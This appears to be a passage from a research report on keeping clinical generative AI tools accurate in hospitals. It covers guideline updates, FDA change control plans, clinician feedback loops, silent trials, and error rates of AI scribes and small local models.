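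Leaving out part of a revision was much more common than repeating old advice. Qwen3-4B failed to include the whole revision in 41.5% of cases, but kept outdated content in only 5.9% of its responses. Often it omitted a condition, such as which patients should get the treatment, or stated the recommendation too strongly or too weakly. Some omissions were harmless. Two clinicians reviewed 300 responses, found 144 incomplete, and judged 61 of those clinically wrong.

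GPT-5 extracted the guideline changes, verified them and scored the responses, so its mistakes could have affected the whole experiment. The clinicians agreed with its completeness scores 85% of the time and were somewhat stricter, so the automated scoring is unlikely to have produced the whole gap.

A language model's answer depends on both its prompt and the patterns it learned in training. Replacing a retrieved document changes only the prompt. If the model saw the old advice thousands of times in training, it may still be likely to repeat that advice even when the new document is in the prompt. Vladika and colleagues note that models sometimes answer from what they learned in training instead of from the retrieved information.

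The document may also omit information the model needs. A page with the 2021 kidney equation might not mention the old race factor, and a model that has often seen eGFR adjusted for Black patients could then apply the factor to the new result. Adding "do not adjust for race" to the page would address this particular error, but somebody has to anticipate the error first.

Software can also retrieve too much. Guan and colleagues describe a case in which a model found the correct guideline but answered wrongly after a web search added other documents. *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support* found the same kind of error in neurology, where a model merged contradictory guidelines on a small hole between the heart's upper chambers. Even if a hospital removes old guidelines from its search index, it can't remove old notes from a patient's chart. The model will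 keep receiving the old reasoning if those notes explain a decision by the old rule.

### Four ways to adapt

A hospital can edit the prompt, replace the guidelines its software retrieves, fine-tune the model (continue its training on new examples) or switch to another model. The times in the table are rough estimates that assume the hospital already has a way to test the result.

| Method | What it needs | Time | What it can break |
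|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the prompt | A clear statement of the new rule and some test charts | Hours to days | Other instructions in the same prompt |
| Replace retrieved guidelines | The current document, labeled with its date and country, and removal of the old one | Days | Answers for which the software fetches irrelevant or conflicting text |
| Fine-tune | Hundreds or thousands of reviewed examples and a way to train the model | Weeks to months | Skills that the new examples don't cover |
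| Change the model | Tests for every task, but no training data | Days to months | Any prompt written for the old model |

Zeng and colleagues tested adding an instruction to Qwen3-4B's prompt to put the updated evidence ahead of conflicting older advice. The share of responses with outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, and clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. But the share that included the whole revision hardly changed, going from 58.5% to 59.3%. A prompt edit is a sensible first response to an urgent change because it is quick to make and easy to reverse. In the kidney example, the added instruction could be to copy the laboratory's eGFR and never calculate one.

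In Guan and colleagues' experiment, one retrieval tool raised GPT-5's accuracy on current guidelines from 79.7% to 85.3%, while another lowered it to 76.6%. The 79.7% baseline is higher than the 70.7% above, apparently because this comparison left out invalid answers and "I don't know." The experiment also differs from the hepatitis study, which supplied one correct document rather than a general search tool.

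Huang and colleagues compared several methods on one small model, Qwen3-4B, using updated cancer guidelines. They measured how often the model assigned the correct cancer stage in 1,992 cases. They also used HealthBench Professional, a test built from clinicians' real conversations with chatbots, to check whether the model's broader medical skills had worsened.

| Method | Correct cancer stage | HealthBench score |
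|---|---|---|
| No update | 57.6% | 0.247 |
| Fine-tuning, best version | 64.8% | 0.263 |
| Retrieval, two versions | 59.6% and 60.0% | 0.177 and 0.195 |
| Knowledge editing, two versions | 63.8% and 57.9% | 0.099 and 0.087 |

Knowledge editing is meant to change particular facts in a model without retraining it on a large set of examples. Here it seriously damaged the model's broader skills. Retrieval also lowered the HealthBench score, perhaps because the added cancer text interfered with the model's answers to unrelated questions. If so, a hospital could avoid much of the loss by retrieving guidelines only for questions that need them.

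Fine-tuning did best, but its training questions targeted recommendations that this particular model had rejected, and the results depended on the question format. The best format grouped related cases and made the model match each one to a shared list of answers. Training on short-answer questions about the same updates gave only 62.7%. The team built its questions from 2,530 patient vignettes and had clinicians review samples. A hospital would have to repeat part of this work whenever the guidelines changed.

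Switching models may be easier than updating one. Without any special updating, Claude Opus 4.6 staged 67.3% of the cases correctly and GPT-5.4 staged 65.1%, and both scored above 0.5 on HealthBench. Both are much larger and may cost more to run, but a hospital that can use one has little reason to fine-tune a small model for this task. A newer model can still have learned an old guideline better than the one that replaced it, so it needs testing on recent guideline changes.

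Tests can also go out of date. Huang and colleagues used a set of lung cancer questions whose answer key was largely outdated. After the best fine-tuning, the model's score on these questions fell from 32.7% to 23.2%. On liver cancer questions whose guideline hadn't changed, its score rose from 63.1% to 82.1%. A hospital that relied on the lung cancer questions might have rejected the update because the model no longer gave the old answers.

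### Planned changes to medical devices

When software is legally a medical device, its maker may need the FDA's permission before changing it. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get permission for certain changes in advance. Congress authorized these plans, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A maker that follows its plan doesn't have to file a new submission for each change, provided the device remains safe and effective.

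The FDA issued *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The August version is the current guidance for AI devices. It is not binding, and it recommends that a plan have three parts:

- a description of the specific changes the maker intends to make
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including how the maker will manage data and retrain the model
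- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the maker will reduce the risks

The maker of a tool that drafts X-ray reports might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan would specify the images, the tests and the scores the new version must reach before release. Planning for a future guideline would be harder, because nobody yet knows what it will recommend. The maker could describe how it would replace one published formula with another, but a change beyond the plan could require a new submission.

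Few makers seem to use this option. Patryk Dabek and colleagues studied plans from 2023 to 2025 and found that most makers of AI devices did not have one, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

Generative devices raise a further problem because their makers often don't control the language models inside them. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative devices and took public comments until October 19. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA paper notes that these devices may change when the underlying model is updated. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* (2026) adds that makers may need to monitor that model as well as their own. The FDA paper is neither draft nor final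 guidance, as Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target*, so it does not yet change what makers have to do.

### Generative tools outside device regulation

Many clinical generative models never go through this process. The law excludes several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device, including administrative software and some software that stores or displays patient records. It also excludes some tools that advise clinicians, if the clinician can independently review the basis for the advice. This exclusion does not cover software that analyzes medical images or signals.

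An AI scribe that only drafts visit notes isn't usually regulated as a medical device, and neither are many tools that summarize charts or draft replies to patients. A tool that interprets an X-ray and drafts the report usually is. The intended use matters more than the technology, so a chart summarizer could become a device if its maker promoted it for diagnosing a stroke. The FDA has also relaxed its oversight of tools whose output clinicians can review, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*.

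Independent review is less likely to catch outdated advice than a wrong fact. A doctor can check a potassium result against the chart, but will only notice that a recommendation follows last year's guideline if they know the guideline has changed.

A hospital that uses an unregulated tool can still write its own change plan. For the change in the kidney equation, it could rerun agreed test cases, as Stanford does, using charts of patients whose eGFR falls on different sides of 60 under the old and new versions. The set should include patients of different races, because the new equation moved some people below the threshold and others above it.

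## Why does so little of what clinicians notice reach the model?

A hospital often learns of a wrong sentence in a summary only if the clinician who read it reports it. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, found that clinicians at a Belgian university hospital rated fewer than 1% of an AI assistant's answers in routine use. Even when a clinician reports an error, the error may not be fixed, because the person who receives the report often can't see what the model read or change how it works.

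### Six links with different owners

Suppose a patient stopped taking a blood thinner in March, but a chart summary still lists it as a current drug because the serialization code left out the end date. Six things have to happen before the next patient's summary improves, and different organizations may control them.

| Link | In this example | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A pharmacist sees that the drug is out of date | The clinician |
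| Report | She marks the summary as wrong and explains why | The clinician, using a form that the hospital or EHR company designed |
| Trace | Software attaches the model's input and version to her report | Whoever runs the software that builds the prompt |
| Judge | Someone compares the input with the chart and finds that the end date is missing | The hospital, if it can see the input |
| Change | A programmer adds the end date | The owner of the faulty part, here the serialization code |
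| Test | Someone reruns this summary and others like it | Whoever made the change, and ideally the hospital too |

Losses at each link multiply. If each one worked 70% of the time, only about 12% of errors would lead to a tested change:

0.7^6 ≈ 0.12

A better reporting form therefore has limited benefit, because even if clinicians reported every error they noticed, the figure would rise only to 17%.

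Many hospitals depend on other companies for the later steps in getting what clinicians notice to the model. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analyzed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals and estimated that 77% of US hospitals used generative AI. Of those, 85% had tools from a third-party developer, 61% from their EHR company and 29% from their own staff. Many had more than one source. In most cases, even the "self-developed" tools were probably commercial models with the hospital's own prompts.

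Among hospitals that used AI to write discharge summaries, 67% got the tool only from their EHR company. These hospitals can judge that a summary is wrong, but they may have to ask the company to change the code. If the error comes from the language model, the company may have to ask the model's supplier to fix it. Epic's drafting tool in Groningen, for example, ran on an OpenAI model.

Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, uses the term "accountability vacuum" for situations in which nobody has clearly assigned the duty to monitor and correct a clinical AI system, or nobody carries it out. Such a vacuum can exist even where laws apply. The United States has several relevant laws, but Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, note that no single agency follows a system from approval through everyday use. A hospital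 can assign some of this responsibility in its contract by specifying who must answer an error report and how soon.

The Belgian hospital, Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc in Brussels, controls nearly the whole feedback loop. It runs an open model, Qwen3-235B, on its own $400,000 server, so the supplier can't replace the model without the hospital's knowledge. The project team sorts incident reports as they arrive and reviews them at monthly meetings. It also records which model version produced each answer. A group of physicians tries each new version on real cases first, and the team uses their feedback to decide whether to release it to everyone.

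Privacy rules could still make tracing harder there. Griot and colleagues write that the assistant stores no data outside the running session. This protects patients, but an investigator may have to fetch the record again, and someone may have changed it by then.

### How much feedback arrives

In the one-month Brussels pilot, 28 senior physicians rated 47 of 815 answers (5.8%), 25 positively and 22 negatively. The hospital then opened the assistant to all its physicians, nurses and students. Between May 8 and October 13, 2025, 1,028 people had 14,910 conversations with it and sent 20,225 messages. The team received 190 ratings, 90 positive and 100 negative, which is 0.9% of the number of messages.

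Griot and colleagues suspect that the pilot's rate was unusually high because the physicians had volunteered and knew they were being studied. They also give reasons why clinicians often leave no feedback. Clinicians are busy, the software let them continue without rating anything, and they had little reason to rate an answer that was good enough. Choosing a reason or writing a comment took further effort.

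The drop matters most for faults that affect few patients. Suppose a fault spoils 50 answers, and clinicians report each one independently at the same rate as they rated answers in general. The team has about a 95% chance of getting at least one report at the pilot's rate, but only a 39% chance at a rate of 1%. If the same fault spoils 500 answers, even a 1% rate will almost certainly produce a report, and the later links become the main problem.

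At Stanford, about 5% of ChatEHR's users gave any feedback, and two-thirds of it was positive. If the 5% refers to the 1,075 routine users, just over 50 people gave feedback. Shah and colleagues also give approval rates for particular tasks, such as 72.6% for summarizing a patient's history and 95.6% for identifying barriers to discharge, but not the number of ratings each rate is based on.

The approval rate for summaries looks high given that Stanford's automated checker flagged at least two unsupported claims in half of the live summaries it examined. Clinicians may have missed these errors or considered them trivial. The checker may also have flagged some claims wrongly, as human reviewers found Duke's checker had done with Scout's answers. The ratings alone can't show which explanation is right.

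PACS-AI, the imaging platform in Montreal, collected feedback at a much higher rate. Over 13 weeks ending August 3, 2026, clinicians submitted 638 ratings, covering 14.9% of the reports it returned. After giving a negative rating, they can choose from a short list of reasons, which takes less effort than writing a comment. The platform had only 25 physician and fellow users, about 20 of them still active. If those 20 supplied all the ratings, each gave about 32 on average, so the high rate could reflect a small, committed group. Most of the models were predictive, and a cardiologist can check an ejection fraction faster than a page of prose. Some ratings came from silent trials.

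The reasons behind the 140 negative ratings are more useful than the total:

| Reason | Ratings |
|---|---|
| Missed a clinically relevant finding | 41 |
| Disagreement about a measurement | 33 |
| Unclear or wordy text | 24 |
| Wrong series or wrong side of the body | 19 |
| Too slow | 14 |
| Other | 9 |

Retraining a model would not fix slow responses and would probably do little about images from the wrong series. Those two reasons account for 33 of the 140 complaints. Without the list of reasons, a developer might have counted all 140 as failures of the model. Kadoury and colleagues conclude that feedback needs fixed categories linked to the model version, and that free-text impressions are not enough to drive corrections.

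But a fixed category can also mislead. One Brussels physician marked an answer as a hallucination because it said doctors were considering palliative care, which was not in the notes, but added that the statement was true. Another gave a thumbs-up to an answer about eye surgery, which a program counting thumbs would have recorded as a success, and then explained that the answer was wrong. According to the surgeon's letter, the operation had moved one muscle and shortened another, but the assistant attributed both procedures to the same muscle.

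Clinicians rarely left detailed comments. They reported four omissions from summaries during the pilot, and only one report gave details. In that case, the hospital had not indexed its pathology results correctly in FHIR, so the assistant could not find them. A better language model would not have fixed this fault in the data path. If the report had said only "omission," the team would have had much less information for tracing the fault.

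Surveys can collect more detail, but clinicians tire of them too. In *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine*, a small 2026 pilot, 20 of 28 clinicians answered the first survey and 17 of 35 answered the last. About nine in ten respondents reported regular use both times, but overall use could still have fallen, because clinicians who had stopped using the tool may also have ignored the survey.

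Some feedback does lead to changes. *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* describes a project at UCHealth in Colorado, where GPT-4 drafted replies in nine clinics between September 2023 and March 2024. The team repeatedly revised the prompts in response to feedback, for example by adding the treatment plan from the clinician's last note and emphasizing that replies should be concise. A hospital that controls its own prompts can realistically make changes like these because they don't require retraining.

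Stanford adds clinicians' judgments of some automations, such as the hospice suggestions, to the test cases it reruns after a model update, so it can check whether the new version repeats past mistakes. Such feedback is harder to collect for open-ended chat, where nobody has to record a decision after reading an answer. Some of the automations have no performance figures because Stanford introduced them before it collected this feedback consistently.

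### Why ratings do not measure accuracy

Clinicians choose which outputs to rate, and they may be more likely to rate one that annoyed them. Suppose a model writes 1,000 reports, 100 of which are wrong. Clinicians recognize every error. They rate 40% of the wrong reports, all negatively, and 12% of the correct ones, all positively:

negative ratings = 100 × 0.40 = 40

positive ratings = 900 × 0.12 = 108

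share negative = 40 ÷ (40 + 108) ≈ 27%

The ratings make the model look almost three times as bad as it is, since the true error rate is 10%.

Missed errors have the opposite effect on the figure. A clinician who doesn't notice that a report is wrong will treat it like a correct one, so there is a 12% chance that she rates it, and if she does, the rating will be positive. The next table keeps the same 1,000 reports and 100 errors, and changes only how many errors clinicians notice.

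| Wrong reports that clinicians notice | Negative ratings | Positive ratings | Share negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 108 | 27% |
| 50 | 20 | 114 | 15% |
| 25 | 10 | 117 | 8% |
| 10 | 4 | 119 | 3% |

If clinicians notice about 32 of the 100 errors, 10% of the ratings are negative, which happens to match the error rate. But nobody looking only at the ratings could know that two effects had canceled out.

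Clinicians' ratings depend only on the errors they notice, so even knowing exactly how often they rate good and bad reports wouldn't reveal how many errors a model makes. A model that makes 100 errors, half of which clinicians notice, gets the same ratings as a model that makes 50 errors, all of which they notice, even though the first is clearly worse for patients.

Trends in ratings can also mislead. Suppose a supplier's update doubles the number of wrong reports to 200, but the new text is so fluent that clinicians notice only 40 of them instead of 50. The share of negative ratings falls from 15% to 12%, and a hospital could easily conclude that the update was an improvement.

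In Montreal, approval rose over the 13 weeks, and the dashboard can prompt a review if approval falls below a level the hospital sets. That should catch an obvious failure but would miss an update like the one above. Kadoury and colleagues note that clinicians look at flagged and disputed cases more often than others, so agreement rates are biased estimates of accuracy.

To estimate the error rate, a hospital has to choose which outputs to check itself. Griot and colleagues suggest regularly sampling conversations or having another model look for unsafe answers. If the Brussels team had checked 190 randomly chosen answers against the record and the true error rate was 10%, its estimate would usually have been between 6% and 14%. The same number of voluntary ratings can't provide such a range, but they are useful for finding particular faults to investigate.

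### What edits can and cannot show

Clinicians who never click a rating button still edit drafts, so edits provide much more data than ratings. If the hospital keeps both versions, a program can compare each draft with the final text without extra work for clinicians. But it is hard to know why a clinician made a change.

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* followed 100 physicians at a large academic hospital outside the English-speaking world, who answered 919 messages over 16 weeks. They started from the AI's draft in 58% of replies, and 43% of those replies used a large part of the draft, which the study defined as a match of at least 10%. Drafts therefore contributed substantially to only about a quarter of all replies, less than half the share a hospital would have reported if it had counted how often physicians selected a draft.

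The study scored edits by the words that the draft and final message had in common. This is a reasonable way to measure how much text physicians kept, but not to find errors. Suppose a draft says, "You can stop taking the warfarin before the procedure on Monday," and the physician changes "stop" to "continue." The two sentences share 10 of their 11 words, although the edit may have prevented a blood clot. If she instead rewrites a correct message in a warmer tone, the score falls sharply even though no fact has changed.

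Software could first pick out edits that probably concern facts, such as changes to numbers, drug names, "no," "left" or "right." A person or another language model would have to sort the rest. Unless the edits are sorted this way, a high editing rate, such as the one for the Taiwanese handover drafts, is weak evidence of how often the model was wrong.

Even a factual edit doesn't always correct a mistake by the model. A doctor may add a laboratory result that arrived after the model wrote the draft, as probably happened with some of the overnight summaries at Stanford, or something she knows that nobody had written down. The first edit suggests that the software should run later, and the second that the record was incomplete. Retraining the model on either edit would teach it to write things that were not in its input.

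Edits to images are easier to interpret. When a PACS-AI model outlines a region on a scan, the clinician can correct the outline, and the platform saves the correction with the model's version. Kadoury and colleagues consider this more informative than an "agree" or "disagree" because it shows where the clinician would draw the boundary. Developers can use these corrections to retrain the model. However, specialists may disagree about where a tumor ends, and the retrained model could repeat one doctor's habits in every user's results.

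An unedited draft is the hardest to interpret, because the clinician may have checked every sentence and found nothing wrong, or signed it without reading it. If a developer treats every unedited draft as a correct example, the next model may learn from text that nobody checked.

Timing can identify some of these cases. A 300-word draft takes more than a minute to read at ordinary speed, so a signature five seconds after the draft appears suggests that nobody read it properly. Griot and colleagues propose recording similar signals for chat, such as the time before a user's next question. But these signals are ambiguous too, because a quick follow-up question might mean that the first answer was useless or that it was exactly what the doctor needed.

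### How many hospitals check after launch

If clinicians report so little, hospitals need to look for errors themselves. The best national figures are for predictive models. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, analyzed answers from 2,174 hospitals to a 2024 survey. Among the hospitals that used predictive AI, 65.6% had tested most or all of their models for accuracy on local data, 52.9% had tested them for bias, and 53.3% monitored them after launch. All three were done by 46.7% of these hospitals, while 32.6% did none of the three for most of their models.

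*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports slightly higher figures for 2024. Among hospitals that had adopted machine learning, 70.7% tested for accuracy and 56.9% for bias, up from 62.6% and 45% in 2023, and 58.1% monitored models after launch. Everson and colleagues also included hospitals using simpler predictive models.

These percentages probably overstate how well hospitals would detect errors in generated text, which takes more work to check. Hospitals may also count different things as monitoring. Stanford distinguishes between whether the software runs, whether its output is right and whether it has any benefit. A hospital with only a dashboard of response times, which covers just the first, could still answer yes to a question about monitoring.

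Everson and colleagues compared hospitals that already used generative AI with those planning to start within a year, accounting for other differences between them. Hospitals that carried out all three checks were 12.1 percentage points less likely to already be using it than hospitals that carried out one. Hospitals that used predictive models from their EHR company were 22.4 points more likely to already be using it than those that relied only on other sources. This suggests that what the EHR company offered may have mattered more than whether the hospital could check it, although a survey at one point in time can't prove that.

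The share of hospitals using generative AI within the EHR rose from 31.5% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. Richwine and colleagues also report a figure of 77% for 2025, but it includes tools outside the EHR, so it isn't directly comparable with the 2024 figure. They give no figures for monitoring, so we can't tell from the two surveys whether monitoring has kept up with adoption.

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all had involved doctors during development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to continue overseeing the system after launch. The article does not name the review, and its claim that monitoring was "entirely absent" goes too far, because a study may not mention what the hospital did after launch. Brussels and Stanford both have formal procedures for reviewing clinicians'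 feedback, so such oversight is at least possible.

Hospitals that want to monitor these models still have little evidence about when to act. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, calls for research into which measurements should trigger a response and how to check a model when correct answers arrive late or are scarce. Montreal's dashboard, for example, lets each hospital choose the approval rate below which staff must investigate, but hospitals don't have good evidence about how many more wrong reports they would catch by setting it at 75% instead of 60%.

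## Does repairing the data path, tracing and feedback close the gap?

If incompatible formats, missing provenance and missing feedback cause most failures, models should do better once hospitals fix these problems. The clearest test of one such repair involved a predictive model at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. In 2020, the model did no better than a coin toss on new patients until its developers changed the file format of the images.

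### The kidney model that flagged every scan

The model reads ultrasound scans of infants whose kidneys are swollen because urine doesn't drain properly. Some of these infants need surgery, while in others the swelling goes away by itself. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) trained the model to tell the two groups apart, using 1,643 kidney scans from 294 patients. They then ran it on 523 scans from current clinic visits without showing the results to the treating doctors, and it classified every scan as needing surgery.

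The team first suspected that differences between the patients explained the poor performance. The new patients were younger, and their right kidney was more often the obstructed one. But adding age and the side of the obstruction to the model raised the area under the curve only from 0.50 to 0.51. The team then noticed that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files, so they saved the new images as JPEGs and ran the test again.

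| Training scans | Test scans | Area under the curve | Surgical cases flagged | Other cases cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Held back from the original collection | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| Original | First trial, as PNG files | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Original | First trial, saved as JPEG files | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Original and first trial | Second trial | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

The second and third rows cover the same patients and training scans, so the change in file handling explains the improvement. This change recovered 0.34 of the 0.40 the model had lost. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and the model may have learned to rely on images without that detail. A radiologist would probably see no difference between the two files.

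The repaired model still flagged about 286 of the 387 scans that did not lead to surgery. It was partly meant to spare infants invasive tests, so a hospital would have gained little from using it at that stage. The developers then created a simple feedback loop by adding the first trial's patients to the training data, and ran a second trial with 711 new scans. The results improved again, but the patients had changed too, so it is unclear how much the retraining contributed.

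Neither of the other two repairs has been tested as directly. Duke's trial of Scout, for example, didn't include a version of Scout without source links, so it couldn't show whether the links helped.

### What silent trials can and cannot find

Both Toronto tests were silent trials. Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026) explain in *STEP* how such a trial can reveal faults in the whole system. The software may miss eligible patients, a job may fail, or a result may arrive too late to be useful. The model may also depend on information that exists in old records but isn't available when the model has to run, such as a physician's final measurements.

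Because clinicians don't see the output, a silent trial can't show whether they would notice a mistake or act on a correct result. A silent trial of generated text also takes more work, because a summary can't be checked against a later event like the decision about surgery used in Toronto.

A 2026 review in *Nature Health* by Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues found 75 silent trials in 16 countries, according to Campanella and colleagues. Only one tested a model that reads ordinary stained tissue slides, and that was Campanella's own model for predicting a lung cancer mutation. Campanella's team has since built reusable software called STEP and used it to run the model silently at three institutions. The *STEP* paper shows that the software can be moved between hospitals, but doesn't report how accurate the model was at each one.

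The trials in the review varied widely in their methods and measures. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), some used measures with little clinical value, while others reported the bare minimum and gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. Because there are no formal guidelines, a vendor could claim that its product had completed a silent trial when the trial had shown only that the software ran.

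Melissa McCradden, a co-author of both the review and the Toronto study, wants silent trials to become mandatory and leads a project to develop guidance for them. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) argues that hospitals lack local evidence of performance, equity and safety. The Toronto result strongly supports requiring that evidence, but a mandate would achieve little without a minimum list of things to measure. Neither Campanella and colleagues nor the university says how many of the 75 trials involved generative models.

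### CathEF's results in 207 patients

CathEF, one of the predictive models on Montreal's PACS-AI platform, went from a silent trial to clinical display and then to monitored use. It estimates ejection fraction from coronary angiogram videos. Doctors often can't get an echocardiogram during an angiogram, so an estimate from the video could help them decide on treatment immediately.

Kadoury and colleagues compared CathEF's estimates with echocardiograms taken within seven days for 207 patients with acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, at two Canadian hospitals. The area under the curve was 0.84 for detecting an ejection fraction of 50% or less and 0.90 for 40% or less. When CathEF's developers tested it on older data, the area under the curve was 0.911 for detecting a reduced ejection fraction, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Deep neural networks trained to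 estimate reduced left ventricular ejection fraction*. The patients differed, but the figures suggest that CathEF lost little accuracy, if any, when it moved to live data.

We would expect this if good infrastructure prevents the usual decline. But nobody ran CathEF without PACS-AI's routing and checks, so it might have done equally well with a simpler connection. Kadoury and colleagues also don't separate the results of the silent trial from those of monitored use.

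CathEF did worse when the blocked vessel was the right coronary artery. Its developers had trained it on videos of the left coronary artery, which may contain less useful information about these patients, and correct file formats wouldn't fix that. CathEF also did worse when the echocardiogram came more than two days after the video. In those cases the model may have been right at the time, since the heart can recover or deteriorate in the days after a heart attack.

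The number of procedures in which clinicians consulted one of the platform's models rose from roughly 50 to 110 a month over six months. Kadoury and colleagues did not measure whether patients did better.

### Retesting at a new site or after an update

The software, the model or the hospital's data can change after a silent trial ends. PACS-AI and Stanford use three kinds of retest that would catch different changes.

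| Test | What stays fixed | A fault it would catch | A fault it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten benchmark exams at each new PACS-AI site | The images and the expected predictions | A software library that resizes images differently | A wrong label on the new hospital's own images |
| Stanford's reference cases, rerun when a model changes | The records, prompt and correct answers | A new model version that overlooks a diagnosis | A field that disappears from the live record |
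| Stanford's second extraction of the same patients' records | The patients | A renamed field or a failed retrieval | A field that was missing from the start |

A PACS-AI site passes the benchmark exams if it reproduces the developers' predictions. This confirms that the software behaves the same way, but not that the predictions are correct, so a site in Ottawa would pass even if its model repeated an error made in Montreal.

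Ten exams are also too few to find uncommon faults by chance. Suppose a site's software can't properly decode one type of image compression, which 5% of exams use. If the developers choose the exams at random, the chance that at least one has that compression is:

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40, or 40%

Choosing an exam for each common scanner and compression type would be a better use of the ten.

Stanford's two tests work best together. A hospital that only reran saved cases could get perfect scores for years while its live feed deteriorated, because the saved cases never pass through the feed again. The second extraction can detect this deterioration, but somebody has to decide whether each difference is a fault. A changed potassium value might mean that the export is broken or that the laboratory corrected a result. Both tests could miss a new nursing form if staff use it only for new patients.

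Neither of Stanford's tests covers the open-ended questions that clinicians type into ChatEHR.

### Errors with nothing missing from the input

ChatEHR had direct access to patients' records and still averaged more than two unsupported claims per summary. Some of these errors could have come from a faulty conversion of the record. AI scribes are a better test because their main input is the consultation rather than a converted record.

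*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations. Most were recorded or simulated visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40. One AI model searched the resulting 565 notes for possible errors. Two models then tried to refute each suspected error, and a third settled disagreements. At least one error survived this check in 31.3% of the notes.

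Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations that could not have happened, because the consultations were by telephone. In one case, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but couldn't, yet the note included a physical examination that described the patient's rash. The information needed to avoid this error was already in the audio, so a better data feed would not have helped.

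The study's results also allow a rough estimate of how much a connection to the patient's record might help. The scribes had no access to the record, and some invented the patient's identity or the date, which a connected system would normally fill in automatically. Excluding these two kinds of error lowers the share of notes with a failure to 24.8%, so the connection would have fixed about a fifth of the faulty notes. It might also have prevented some mistakes about drugs and allergies, or added new ones by bringing in outdated entries.

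These rates depend heavily on the reviewers' instructions. When Fox and colleagues replaced the strict instruction with a lenient one, the share of suspected errors that the same model confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Clinicians who checked a sample agreed with the strict panel on 32 of the 33 errors it had confirmed. But one of them reviewed nine suspected errors that the panel had rejected and considered all nine genuine, so the 31.3% is probably too low by a clinician's standard. A hospital that changed its checker while repairing its data feed could easily confuse the effects of the two changes.

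*From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) tested ten language models on diagnostic cases, comparing the effect of missing information with that of errors the models made anyway. The models were right 91.0% of the time when they received the complete case, but only 74.2% when they had to decide which evidence to gather. Accuracy was 86.5% when the evidence was selected with knowledge of the diagnosis, so most of the loss seems to have come from gathering the wrong evidence.

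This supports the view that incomplete input does more damage than poor reasoning, at least on these cases. But here the evidence was missing because the models hadn't requested it. In a hospital, the same wrong diagnosis could result from a broken laboratory connection or from a model that never requested the results, and repairing the connection would help only with the first problem.

### Small models in Lausanne

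Many hospitals can't send patient data to an outside company or afford the hardware for a large model. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* (2026) tested six open models that Lausanne University Hospital could run itself. They had 8 to 24 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training.

The models received clean input. The researchers removed identifying details from the French-language records for most of the tasks, deleted empty fields, arranged the content in the order clinicians preferred and added clear headings. If untidy data were the main obstacle, the models should have done well.

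The models did well only at finding information. When the researchers hid two sentences about a purple dinosaur in discharge letters and asked the models what color the dinosaur was, the best model had an F1 score of 99.8 out of 100. When the models had to identify side effects of cancer immunotherapy in real discharge letters, the best score was 35. Clinicians were not consistently satisfied with any model's patient-friendly letters or suggestions for diagnosis and treatment. Summaries also scored poorly, but the researchers graded them by word overlap, which is a weak measure of quality.

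The choice of model also made a large difference on the same letters. Clinicians reviewed English translations of 20 discharge letters and found invented content in none of Mistral-Small's and 11 of Meditron3-Phi4's. Meditron3-Phi4 is a version of Phi4 with extra medical training, but only two of Phi4's own translations had invented content. The researchers blame the extra training, which had left the model unable to write long outputs.

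Size alone doesn't explain the poor results. On a test of finding names, dates and other identifying details, the best of the six models scored 34, while an older type of model that the hospital had trained on 3,010 of its own documents scored 94. The older model only labels text and can't write a summary, but its score shows how much local training can help with a narrow task. Tcherepanova and colleagues also found that Qwen3 8B came close to a model with 120 billion parameters on a test of medical French. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, several locally run models retrieved patient information accurately but still made some clinically significant errors.

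The Lausanne models date from early 2025 or before, and the researchers gave them no examples, additional training or search tools. Current models would probably do better. But there seems to be no published study in which a hospital replaced the model in a live tool, left the rest unchanged and compared the error rates. ChatEHR's small improvement between July and the autumn of 2025 doesn't show whether a better model reduces errors, because its users and their questions changed too. Stanford could provide some of the missing evidence by publishing its reference-case scores for each model version.

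### When a correct output changes little

Even an accurate tool may have little effect on care. Shah and colleagues report that clinicians agreed with most of ChatEHR's suggestions for hospice care, but only 20% of the patients they confirmed were referred to inpatient hospice. The relevant service saw 50% of the surgical patients confirmed for joint medical care. Some patients may have declined, and the hospital has no dedicated hospice unit. Improving the data feed or the model would not remove either obstacle.

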